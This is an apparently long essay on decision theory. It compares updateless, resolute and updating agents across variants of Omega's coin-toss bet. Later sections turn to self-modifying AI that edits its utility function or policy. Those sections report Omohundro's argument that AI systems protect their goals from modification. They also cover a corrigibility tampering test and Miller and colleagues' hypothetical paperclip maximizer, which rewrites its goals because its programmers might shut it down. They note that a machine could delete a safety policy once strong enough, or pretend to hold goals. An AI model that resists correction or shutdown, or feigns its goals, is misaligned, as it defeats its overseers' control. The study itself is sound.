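Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently devised the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a bet similar to Nesov's. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the person would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Unlike in Nesov's bet, people who always pay come out ahead on either result, by $9,900. People who never pay get nothing.

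Leong took this as a counterexample to the principle that we should consider only possibilities consistent with what we know. A commenter replied that even a person who cares only about the actual world has a reason to pay. Suppose that paying on tails raises the probability that they would have paid on heads by *c*. Paying is then worth

−$100 + *c* × $10,000

in the actual world, which is positive if *c* is above 1%. Leong accepted the objection and suggested charging $200 on one side, so that people could not simply assume they would make the same choice on both. But even someone charged $200 would have a selfish reason to pay if *c* were above 2%.

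A selfish person who sees no connection between the two choices will refuse to pay. The fixed-weight agent pays even if it sees no connection, because its $100 secures $10,000 for its counterfactual self, and it values that gain at $9,000. If its counterfactual self reasons the same way, each of them ends up $9,900 ahead.

All four agents pay in this bet, so it does not separate them, but it helps us interpret a refusal in Nesov's bet. Someone who pays when Omega charges both sides, but refuses when it charges only tails, understands how their choices are connected. They refuse because they give no weight to what a counterfactual self would have won.

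### Partial concern

The bet with a reward of only $101 is a sharper test. Dai proposed it in reply to Fallenstein in 2014, suggesting that an agent could care about excluded worlds, but less than about its own. The fixed-weight agent refuses this bet, while the whole-prior and updateless agents pay. The resolute agent also pays, because it would have resolved to accept a bet with positive expected value.

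Dai also suggested that an agent's utility function might have two parts, with a concern for others that never changes and a concern for itself that shifts as it makes observations. Suppose 90% of the value such an agent places on a dollar comes from the good the dollar could do for others. With a fair coin, both this agent and the fixed-weight agent would want a reward of at least $111.11. But if heads had been nine times as likely as tails, this agent would pay for any reward above $12.35, while the fixed-weight agent would still want at least $111.11.

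An agent might also care less about possibilities that branched off earlier. A reader of Leong's post proposed giving weights of *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on to possibilities that branched off at successively earlier points, with *r* below 1. If *r* is one half, this agent would pay in Nesov's bet if the toss was up to six steps back, but would refuse at seven, because the weight on heads would then be below 0.01. The whole-prior and updateless agents would pay however long ago the toss was.

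In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a bet in which the right weight depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Omega asks for $10 on tails and offers $100 on heads. The coin is biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the person watches some demonstration tosses.

Suppose that all 20 demonstration tosses land tails. The probability of tails on the next toss is then 21/22. In version A, Omega considers what the person would do after seeing this particular demonstration. Paying is worth

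1/22 × $100 − 21/22 × $10 = −$5

so an updateless agent refuses. In version B, the chance of a reward on heads is the total probability that the person would pay, counting every demonstration they might have seen. The updateless agent now pays, just as it would with a fair coin.

To match these choices, an updating agent would need a sympathy weight of 1/21 in version A but need to act as if its weight were 1 in version B, where paying also helps selves who saw other demonstrations. The whole-prior agent adjusts automatically because it adds up the effects of paying in every world. The fixed-weight agent pays in both versions.

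### A digit of pi

Omega could use a logical coin instead of a real one. It tells the person that the 10,000th digit of pi is even and asks for $100. It says it would have paid them $10,000 if the digit had been odd and it had predicted that they would pay when the digit was even. Someone who had thought odd and even equally likely would have valued the policy of paying at $4,950, as with the real coin. But once they know the digit is even, they also know there is no possible world in which it is odd.

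Julian Stastny, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks preferences about impossible worlds are nonsensical. If the whole-prior agent cares only about possible worlds, it will refuse to pay once it knows the digit. The algebra of sympathy weights would still work if the agent cared about impossible worlds too, but it is hard to see what it would be caring about. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so in a world where an even digit is odd, Omega both pays and does not pay.

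Dai's suggestion that all possible worlds are real does not help here. A commenter on *UDT agents as deontologists* ("UDT" stands for updateless decision theory) notes that an updateless agent still considers every value of a digit it already knows, and most of those values occur in no possible world.

*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* argues that real and logical coins are more alike than they seem. If the universe is deterministic, a coin that landed tails could not have landed heads either. We can describe a consistent world in which it landed heads, but only because we lack information about the toss. The post also explains how Omega's prediction can be well defined. Omega only has to work out how the person would respond to the message "the digit is even", not imagine an impossible world. That question has an answer whether or not the message is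 true.

This explains how Omega can make the bet, but not whom the payer is helping. The post avoids the problem by charging $100 whether the digit is odd or even, so payers always end up $9,900 ahead. In that version the payer benefits in the actual world and doesn't need to care about an impossible one. A commenter pointed out that evidential agents would also pay if they thought the two choices were closely enough correlated.

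One way to find a less peculiar beneficiary for the one-sided bet is to consider another possible world. Stastny notes that Omega might have bet on the opposite parity there, and the person's choice could then matter to someone who really could have existed. This works only if Omega could have picked either parity.

A commenter on Stastny's post suggested a chain of concern instead. An agent who knows that the digit is odd has no direct reason to care about one who "knows" that it is even. But it may care about an agent who doesn't know the parity and so has reason to take both of the others seriously. The payer's concern would then be for someone with less knowledge, perhaps their own earlier self, which is closer to loyalty than to sympathy for a counterfactual self.

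The resolute agent pays if it resolved to do so before learning the digit. The updateless agent pays if its prior doesn't settle whether the digit is even or odd, and refuses if its prior already includes all of mathematics.

### A coin tossed a million years ago

The resolute agent needs an earlier moment at which to resolve to pay, and Fallenstein devised a case without one. Omega says it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever been in a position to gain by committing to pay. In 2010 Fallenstein concluded that people should refuse to pay.

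By 2014 Fallenstein had changed position. If the coin had landed the other way, the people who see a blue sky would never have existed, but Omega might still have worked out what they would do and rewarded the people under the green sky accordingly. The choices of people who never exist could therefore affect the real world. If those people reasoned "I am conscious, so I must be real" and refused to pay, real people would lose the reward. Fallenstein argued that merely possible people reason just as we do, so if we refuse on these grounds, they will too.

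A commenter asked whether there might have been an earlier moment when resolving to pay was worthwhile. People have always known that the sky is blue, but until Omega explained the bet they did not know what its colour implied. If they had thought Omega as likely to reward people under a blue sky as to charge them, a resolution to pay would have been worth the usual $4,950. The case rules this out only if the person has always known the terms of the bet as well as the colour of the sky.

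The resolute agent then refuses. The whole-prior and updateless agents pay if their prior gives a green sky a probability of one half, and the fixed-weight agent pays too. This test distinguishes keeping resolutions from choosing updatelessly, but it does not distinguish updateless choice from whole-prior preferences.

An updateless agent's choice also depends on how far back its prior goes. In a comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai mentions the option of becoming updateless with respect to the prior one has at the time of the change. Someone who did this today would pay on a coin tossed tomorrow, but would refuse to pay under the blue sky because their prior already excludes a green sky.

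Agents that commit to updateless choice may still disagree about what the commitment covers. Suppose an agent makes this commitment on Monday, and on Tuesday Omega asks it for money based on a prediction Omega made on Sunday. According to Stastny, an agent that began as a causal decision theorist would refuse, because a commitment made on Monday could not have influenced Sunday's prediction. One that began as an evidential decision theorist could still pay, because its commitment was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

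### When the prior looks foolish

A prior can be read as expressing an agent's beliefs or how much the agent cares about each world. The two readings lead to different choices when the agent decides that its old prior was foolish. An agent can come to think that its beliefs were mistaken, but no fact about the worlds can show that it cared about them by the wrong amounts.

No-mega is a predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a 1% chance of meeting No-mega and a 99% chance of meeting Omega. Under that prior, paying Omega was worth 0.99 × $4,950 = $4,900.50, and refusing was worth $100. The agent meets Omega and the coin lands tails. On reflection, and without any new evidence about predictors, it decides it should have started with a 40% chance of meeting No-mega. With that prior, paying was worth $2,970 and refusing was worth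 $4,000.

Now an updateless agent that can correct its prior refuses to pay. The whole-prior agent pays, because its weights represent what it cares about and giving No-mega's world more weight would mean adopting new values. The resolute agent also pays, because it made its resolution before it changed its mind. The fixed-weight agent would have refused all along. Refusing brings $10,000 to the self who meets No-mega, while paying brings the same amount to the self who sees heads but costs the agent $100.

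But a standard updateless agent never corrects its prior either, so it would also pay. The test distinguishes belief from value only in agents that treat their prior as open to correction.

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, considers a case in which Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks for $100 every week because of that toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. An updateless agent that accepts the bet once will accept it every week. After a hundred weeks, it has given up $10,000 for the sake of a world in which it would have received $1 million. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish for paying by then, and more so if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

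A strange prior can also stop an agent from paying. In Demski's Lizard World, the inhabitants reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to update. If an agent's prior gives this world a probability of one in a million and the lizards' reward is worth more than about $4.95 billion, the agent will refuse to pay Omega even when it knows that it is on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior is likely to include many such possibilities.

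As one remedy, Demski considers having the agent choose by a prior updated on its observations up to some past date, and keep moving that date forward. Such an agent would pay Omega at first and eventually stop. Demski does not insist that this rule is correct, and imagines a critic who says that an updateless agent passes up gains in its own world only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski answers that a reason from a bad prior need not be a good one.

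One could also treat the prior as the result of a bargain between hypotheses. A hypothesis might agree to give up $100 once so that another can gain $10,000, but not every week without limit. But in a single bet the heads world has nothing to offer in return, so Demski has to assume that the payment is part of some larger bargain.

Demski believes we are still working out which prior we ought to endorse. If we wanted to give an AI our own prior but could not tell which of two candidates was ours, we would want the AI to find out, even though it would then be revising the prior we gave it. Drescher made the related point that if a peculiar prior is coherent, an updateless agent would need "something beyond coherence" to decide whether to use it.

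The contrast between correctable beliefs and uncorrectable values assumes that values cannot be mistaken. Demski compares the idea of a correct prior to moral realism. A moral realist could say that there are also correct degrees of concern for possible worlds, and that an agent can discover its own are wrong. The whole-prior agent could then revise its weights for much the same reasons that an updateless agent corrects its prior.

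### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A prior may also leave out a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its original plan when it thinks of a new possibility. An open-minded agent asks which prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

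Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other player swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other player dares, and −10 if they both dare and crash. The other player predicts her policy perfectly and makes the best response to it. Alice therefore plans to dare whatever happens, expecting the other player to swerve.

The other player dares. It then occurs to Alice that this may be a "crazy" player who dares regardless of her policy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her original plan and dares anyway. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have given crazy players a probability *p* from the start, daring has an expected value of −10*p* and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if *p* is above 1/10.

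An ordinary player who foresees Alice's open-mindedness can exploit it by daring on purpose to make her think of crazy players. She will then swerve and get −1, although a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same opponent. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer following the best policy.

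A reader objected under *Open-minded updatelessness* that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Its authors replied there that Alice gives up no expected value by the prior she now thinks she should have had. That is true, but a closed-minded agent does not judge by that prior.

One proposal for choosing *p* is to preserve the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about. This doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, and critics point out that thinking of something new can be evidence about the old ones. The whole-prior agent must instead decide how much to care about worlds with crazy players, because its preferences never covered them and its original weights don't settle the question.

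Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless theories, argued in 2024 that open-mindedness does not remove the conflict between responding to information and committing early. An agent that responds to information can make better choices, but others can exploit how it responds. An agent that commits early avoids this but may act on poor early beliefs. Two such agents playing Chicken may both commit to daring and crash. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use does not help, because that decision also depends on what the agent has learned.

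Soto accepted Yudkowsky's reply that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, but pointed out that agents with different priors will disagree about which information to respond to. In a compromise from the same discussion, a slow-learning part of the agent sets policies for a faster one. The agent would then pay Omega for a long time but might eventually stop.

### Helping by another route

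If payers care about their counterfactual selves, they should want to help those selves in any way they can. Suppose that on heads Omega would have paid a person $10,000 only if it predicted that a certain stranger would burn $50 on tails. Omega explains this after the coin has landed tails. The person's own readiness to pay Omega makes no difference, but they can offer the stranger $60 to burn the money.

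The whole-prior agent values making the offer at $9,940 after updating, and the fixed-weight agent values it at $8,940, so both make it. The updateless agent also makes the offer, because a policy of doing so on tails is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $60 = $4,970 under the prior. The resolute agent resolved only to pay Omega when asked, so it keeps its $60. It would make the offer if it had made Schmied's "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

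A more indirect route would not separate the whole-prior agent from the updateless one, because any effect on the heads world that one takes into account also affects the other's calculation. To find a difference, we would have to ask how they evaluate situations rather than what they choose. For example, two people might each have lost $100 on tails, where one would have received $10,000 on heads and the other nothing. Someone who sympathises with counterfactual selves thinks the first person's situation is better, while someone who follows a policy but values only actual outcomes thinks the two situations are equally good.

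Such sympathy can be coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) allows utility to depend on what other decisions would have led to as well as on what actually happened. It shows that these preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of conditions for maximizing expected utility, if the description of each outcome includes the counterfactual results. The payer's concern is slightly different because it is also about what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way.

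*UDT agents as deontologists* proposes that an updateless agent that pays cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its own act there is right. An act is right if it maximizes the function that the designers built into the agent. Such an agent loses $100 but gets everything it wants, because it has done the right thing. If Omega asked it to give up utility instead of money, it could not comply, since whatever it chose would maximize its utility. A commenter objected that one could describe any agent this way, and no bet could show the description to be false.

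Choices tell us more when people have different reasons for acting updatelessly. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, which Stastny published in 2023, considers what might lead someone to pay who does not already accept an updateless theory. The reasons lead to different verdicts:

| Reason for paying | Omega asks before the person could commit | Omega uses a logical coin | Can it persuade a causal decision theorist? |
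|---|---|---|---|
| A general commitment to choose updatelessly | Refuse | Pay if the commitment came before learning the fact | Yes |
| Preferences about counterfactual worlds | Pay | Refuse unless the preferences cover impossible worlds | No |
| Suspicion of being Omega's simulation | Pay | Unclear | Yes |
| Rejection of all updating theories | Pay | Depends on the prior | Only by giving up causal decision theory |

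The suspicion of being simulated is less dependable than the table suggests. To predict someone who wants paperclips, Omega could simulate a person who reasons identically but wants staplers. The simulated person would then not care whether the real one received the money. Stastny thinks the best reason for adopting an updateless theory is that updating theories rely on dubious reasoning about where, or whether, one exists. But he finds no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts that one has always known.

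The next table lists the predictions for the four agents. We defined whole-prior preferences to match updateless choice when both use the same prior over possible worlds, so any disagreement must come from impossible worlds or from a change in the prior.

| Test | Whole-prior agent | Fixed-weight agent | Resolute agent | Updateless agent | Do the whole-prior and updateless agents agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
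| Omega charges both sides of the coin | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays | Yes |
| $101 reward for $100 | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Yes |
| 20 demonstration tails, version A | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| Digit of pi, now known | Refuses unless it cares about impossible worlds | Refuses unless it cares about impossible worlds | Pays | Pays if its prior left the digit open | Only if the whole-prior agent cares about impossible worlds |
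| Blue sky, with no earlier chance to commit | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Yes |
| Prior on No-mega now judged too low | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays if closed-minded, refuses if open-minded | Only if the updateless agent is closed-minded |
| Paying a stranger to burn $50 | Helps | Helps | Does not help | Helps | Yes |

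## Agents that can rewrite themselves

Two agents that accept the same bets may still work differently inside. This is hard to check in people, but a computer program that looks up a stored rule has different code from one that calculates the utility of each outcome. A program that can edit its own code may also have to choose between these designs. If it expects to meet Omega, it could give itself a rule to pay on tails, or edit its utility function so that paying has higher utility than refusing.

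### Why an agent would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A system considering new goals can judge them only by its present goals, and a future self with different goals will usually do worse by that standard. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. It would refuse, because "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility".

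The talk lists three exceptions:

- The utility function refers to itself. For example, it might reward the agent for every moment at which its stored utility function has the value zero.
- The utility function takes up a lot of storage, and the agent deletes parts that it never expects to use.
- The agent adds a desire for costly revenge and shows it to its opponents, who are then less likely to attack.

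Adopting a desire for revenge, an example Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is the change MacIntosh recommends to the leader in the deterrence dilemma. The example does not refute the argument for protecting goals, because the agent still judges the new desire by its old utility function.

### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their policy model, each action has two parts, an act in the world and the choice of a policy for the next step. In their utility model, the second part is the choice of a utility function, and the agent's next self then does whatever is best by that function. The agent values a course of action by the expected total

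*u*(*h*₁) + γ*u*(*h*₂) + γ²*u*(*h*₃) + …

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the histories up to each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

This leaves open which utility function the agent uses to judge the later steps, and which policy it expects to follow in them. Suppose that a chess program will play ten games, gets utility 1 for each win and expects to win six. It can replace its utility function with one that gives every game a 1, whatever the result. It would then have no reason to play well and would win only one game. Ignoring discounting, three kinds of agent value the two options as follows:

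| Agent | Utility function it uses for later games | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either (the result is the same) | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will really have | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent whose first policy is optimal makes only harmless changes, in that every policy it later adopts chooses acts that are just as good by the original utility function in any situation it actually reaches.

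For ignorant and realistic agents, editing the utility function is only a way of editing the policy, because the new function matters only by affecting what the later self does. Editing the policy can also be seen as editing the utility function, since any policy is optimal for some utility function, as with the man who pays only on Tuesdays. A realistic agent that wants to become a payer therefore has no reason to prefer one kind of edit to the other if both lead to the same acts and other people respond to both in the same way.

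The theorems also assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. Omega violates this assumption, because its payment on heads depends on the code it examines. Suppose a realistic agent hears about Nesov's bet before Omega examines its code. By the agent's present utility function, editing itself to pay on tails has an expected value of $4,950, and leaving itself unchanged has an expected value of zero, so it makes the edit. If the coin lands tails, it then hands over $100, even though refusing would be better by its original utility function, given what it now knows.

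This change would not count as harmless under the theorem, which uses the updating agent's standard for each later act, expected utility conditional on the history so far. The agent chose the edit using expected utility before the toss, and nothing in the model favors either standard when a predictor makes them disagree.

### One edit, three descriptions

Whether this edit changes the agent's goals depends on which view is right. If updating changes preferences, as Christiano holds, an unedited agent will stop caring about the heads world when it sees tails. The edit prevents this, so it preserves the agent's goals, and Omohundro's argument suggests that most agents would want it. If a rational commitment requires new preferences, as MacIntosh holds, the edit replaces a goal, as acquiring a desire for revenge would. If only the way of choosing differs, the agent's goals stay the same with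 or without the edit.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent that has not rewritten itself keeps the same policy and goals when it sees tails and refuses. A policy in this model covers every possible history, so a program may follow a single policy throughout even as its behaviour changes with what it learns. Christiano could reply that the model's utility functions score one history at a time, so they leave out the preference that does change, which is about both worlds.

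All three views allow the edit, but they differ on what a designer should protect. Suppose a designer locks the file containing the utility function and lets the agent edit everything else. On the view that only the way of choosing differs, the agent can still become a payer and its goals are safe. On MacIntosh's view, the locked agent can install only a mechanism for paying, so it will pay but not rationally. On Christiano's view, the lock doesn't protect everything the agent cared about before the toss. The file stays the same after tails, but an agent that updates no longer gives the heads world any weight.

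Formal tests for unwanted goal changes depend on the same classification. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing goals that lead an AI to accept correction, defines when a goal gives an agent an incentive to tamper with that goal. The test caps the value of changing the goal, as judged by the present goal, at the value of keeping it. The incentive exists if the cap changes which acts are best.

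If an agent can become a payer only by editing its utility function, the cap reduces the value of that edit from $4,950 to $0, so the agent has an incentive to tamper. If it can also do so by editing its policy, keeping its goal is worth $4,950 too, and the cap makes no difference. Whether an agent passes can therefore depend on whether its designers let it store a policy, even when its desire for money and its opportunity are unchanged.

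### Freezing values or rewinding them

If observations change what an agent cares about, it has to decide which of its past or present values to keep. In Dai's copying case, one copy of an egoist chooses between taking 1 unit of pleasure for itself and giving 2 units to the other copy. The original egoist wants it to give the 2 units. We can add a third option, in which the chooser gives 3 units to a stranger.

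Suppose that the agent has Dai's design with shrinking concern, so that it once cared about strangers too. What it chooses depends on what it does to its values, and when:

| What the agent does to its values | What the chooser picks |
|---|---|
| Leaves them to change | 1 for itself |
| Freezes them before the copying | 2 for the other copy |
| Freezes them after learning that it is the chooser | 1 for itself |
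| Rewinds them to before its first observation | 3 for the stranger |

An agent that judges these edits by its present values will never rewind. Before the copying, it rates freezing its values at 2, leaving them alone at 1 and rewinding them at 0, because it no longer cares about strangers. Once it knows that it is the chooser, rewinding would lose it the 1 unit it still cares about. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem for systems that learn their values. If learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

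In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai notes that humans need not reason like an AI with shrinking concern, which would keep a fixed copy of its present values. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake that should be undone. Someone who undid all those changes would no longer be selfish. Dai also considers keeping the unstable way of choosing, perhaps because we value having a decision theory that isn't too alien to us, but does not settle on any of the three options.

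The case for rewinding is strongest if one accepts Christiano's view. If it would be a tragedy to lose concern for one's other selves tomorrow, past losses of that concern seem just as bad, and the day one gained the power to edit oneself has no special importance. Christiano nevertheless favoured freezing when Dai asked him. He thought people would want to keep caring about their copies after learning which copy they are, but would not particularly want to undo earlier changes.

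Christiano's reason is that an agent's present values can be a fair compromise among its future selves. If an agent's preferences are about to change at random into either A or B, he thinks it would be worth giving something up to have them change into a suitable mixture of A and B instead. In the copying case, A is concern for one copy and B is concern for the other. A copy that does not yet know its role expects ½ unit on average if the chooser will be selfish, and 1 unit if the chooser will care about both. The right mixture is equal concern for both copies, which the original already has, so freezing its values achieves the compromise.

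This argument doesn't justify rewinding, which would benefit strangers whom neither copy cares about. It also doesn't support every kind of freezing, because Monday's creature, which loves beauty, has no reason to think that its values are a compromise between Tuesday's and Wednesday's.

A reader objected that copies who reason alike could often make mutually beneficial trades without freezing anything. On this account, freezing mainly adds one-way transfers from copies that can help to copies that need help. Dai's example fits the objection, because only one copy has a choice and it gets nothing in return. Christiano's argument must therefore appeal to the time before the copies know their roles. He doubted that one should act on the argument by modifying oneself to prevent a change of preferences, unless doing so required very little sacrifice.

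### What a late edit leaves out

An agent that edits itself on Monday judges the edit by what it believes then and by what it thinks the edit can affect. Stastny pointed out that, for a causal agent, a commitment made on Monday comes too late to influence a prediction Omega made on Sunday. The agent's best edit is therefore a rule to pay only if Omega based its prediction on the edited code.

The resulting payer is strange because its rule includes a date, which makes it treat two offers differently even when the stakes are the same and the predictions are equally accurate. It also has no reason to remove the date later, since it now chooses by that rule. An evidential agent may avoid this restriction.

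Neither agent can recover possibilities that it had ruled out before Monday, such as the green sky in Fallenstein's case. Editing the utility function instead has the same problem. An agent that decides by Monday's standards whether to make itself care about its counterfactual selves will do so only for selves who, as far as it knows on Monday, could still exist. A causal agent will do so only where the edit can influence a prediction.

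An agent that edits itself late can therefore preserve only the goals it still has. On Christiano's view, this agent freezes its concerns as they stand on Monday, without recovering any it had already lost. An agent designed to be updateless from the start can also honour earlier predictions and possibilities, but only as far as the prior its designers gave it includes them.

### Rewriting goals to win trust

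*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical machine that changes its goals to serve its original goal, which is to make paperclips. Its programmers are afraid of it and may turn it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, because the machine would break it as soon as it was safe to do so. The machine therefore rewrites its utility function to care equally about paperclips and its programmers' desires. It later adds the welfare of humanity, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

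According to Miller and colleagues, a machine normally has reason to change its utility function only if it expects to do better by the old one, cares how other agents treat it, and has a utility function that they can at least partly observe. They also ask why a machine would change its goals if it could apparently produce just as many paperclips by keeping its old goals and acting as if it had the new ones. They answer that the best course of action sometimes includes the change itself, as when a villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything the machine values unless its utility function changes.

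The villain cares about the utility function itself, but most of their other examples involve people who care only about what the machine will do. In one, Alice will be nice to the machine only if she expects a reward. Suppose that her being nice raises the machine's utility by 10 and lowers hers by 1, while the reward raises her utility by 3 and lowers the machine's by 3. Once she has been nice, the machine would rather keep the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, so both get 0. If the machine visibly gives itself a large enough dislike of breaking its word, Alice is nice and the machine gets 7 by its old utility function. It also gets 7 if it visibly adopts a policy of rewarding her only when she is nice.

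| What the machine gains | What the other agent responds to | Would a visible conditional policy be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is nice | Whether the machine will reward her | Yes |
| Blackmailers leave it alone | Whether it will give in | Yes |
| A rival accepts $20 of a shared $100 | Whether it will turn down less than $80 | Yes |
| The villain spares what it values | What its utility function is | No |
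| Enemies make green paperclips to spite it | What it really hates | No |

In the last case, the machine makes itself hate green paperclips so that enemies who want to hurt it will make them, which serves its original goal. A policy of pretending to hate them would fool only enemies who could not see its real goals.

The programmers' trust is harder to classify. They want the machine to treat them well in situations that nobody has thought of. A complete policy would cover those situations, but people may find it easier to check a short utility function than a huge list of instructions. The policy would also have to cover the machine's later edits, because otherwise a machine that still wanted only paperclips would delete the policy once it was strong enough. Everitt and colleagues call a policy that always selects itself for the next step "non-modifying", and such a policy could keep the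 programmers safe without giving the machine any new desire.

Rewriting goals carries its own danger, because the machine will judge its next edit by the new goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance by each adopting both goals. A powerful third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. After two voluntary edits, the paperclip maximizer opposes its original goal. It could have guarded against this by making itself refuse any later change that was worse by its original utility function, although allies might then trust it less. A machine that had instead adopted a policy, and kept judging policies by the number of paperclips, would not have accepted the second bargain for the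 sake of thumbtacks.

Miller and colleagues deliberately leave aside which decision theory their machine uses, but the choice of theory affects how much the machine needs to edit itself. An updateless machine that Alice could predict would reward her without changing anything, while one that updates needs either a new goal or a binding policy.

### Three machines that pay

A program can also update on tails and still pay without changing its utility function, if it keeps a record of what its policy is worth in the worlds it has ruled out. The mathematicians Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed an update rule of this kind in 2020, as part of a theory called infra-Bayesianism. Their agent has a set of hypotheses that it cannot assign probabilities to, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the worst of them.

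In their example, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has two hypotheses about its reward. Under Copy, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. Under Reverse, if the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 under Copy and 0.75 under Reverse, while saying what the coin shows has an expected reward of 1 under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse. Always saying "tails" therefore has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25.

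If the agent sees heads and updates both hypotheses in the usual way, it becomes indifferent, because each answer earns 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this by giving each hypothesis two parts. One part contains the probabilities of the worlds that fit the observation, without rescaling them to sum to 1. The other is a single number, the expected utility from the worlds that don't fit. An agent that would say "tails" on tails gets 0.5 from those worlds under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse. After heads, its answers have these values:

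| Answer | Under Copy | Under Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent again prefers "tails", as it did before the toss. With one hypothesis and no predictor, the extra number would be the same for every act, so it would make no difference.

The theory handles Omega by using one hypothesis for each prediction and assigning an enormous reward to any case in which the agent proves the prediction wrong. Because the agent looks only at the worst case, it ignores those rewards. If Omega predicted payment, paying after tails is worth ½ × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950, where the $5,000 is the recorded value of the heads world. If Omega predicted refusal, refusing is worth $0. The agent therefore pays, although it has updated and gives no probability to heads.

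An inspector could now compare this machine with one that stores an instruction to pay and one that has rewritten its utility function to include sympathy for its counterfactual self. All three pay on tails, but they would respond differently to changes in their code:

| | Stored instruction | Rewritten utility function | Separate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of paying that the machine calculates on tails | None | $9,900 | $4,950 |
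| Would it delete the item after tails, if it could? | Yes, if it judges edits only by money in the actual world | No | No |
| What if an engineer replaces its utility function with one that ignores money? | It still pays | It has no reason left to pay | It must recalculate the number |

The answers about deletion assume that Omega's prediction accounts for the deletion. If it does, the machine with the rewritten utility function would count deletion as a $9,900 loss, and the machine with the separate number would count it as a $4,950 loss. The stored instruction is the least secure, unless it also forbids its own removal.

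The parts of real systems may be harder to tell apart. Omohundro expects that the first versions of a system may have goals buried in a complicated algorithm, though a system that plans to edit itself would have good reason to make its goals explicit.

The inspector could easily classify the stored instruction as a policy and the sympathy as a preference. The separate number is harder to classify. It is the part of the updateless sum that comes from excluded worlds, and the translation into sympathy moves that part into the utility function. Appel explains the rule in Christiano's terms, saying that someone who updates in the ordinary way stops caring about the other side of the coin. But we could equally call the number a record that the machine needs to carry out its policy, rather than a preference.

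The inspector could check whether the machine also uses the number to rate how well things have turned out. If it does, the number functions as part of what the machine values. If only the routine that selects acts uses the number, the machine is closer to someone who follows a policy and regrets paying the $100.
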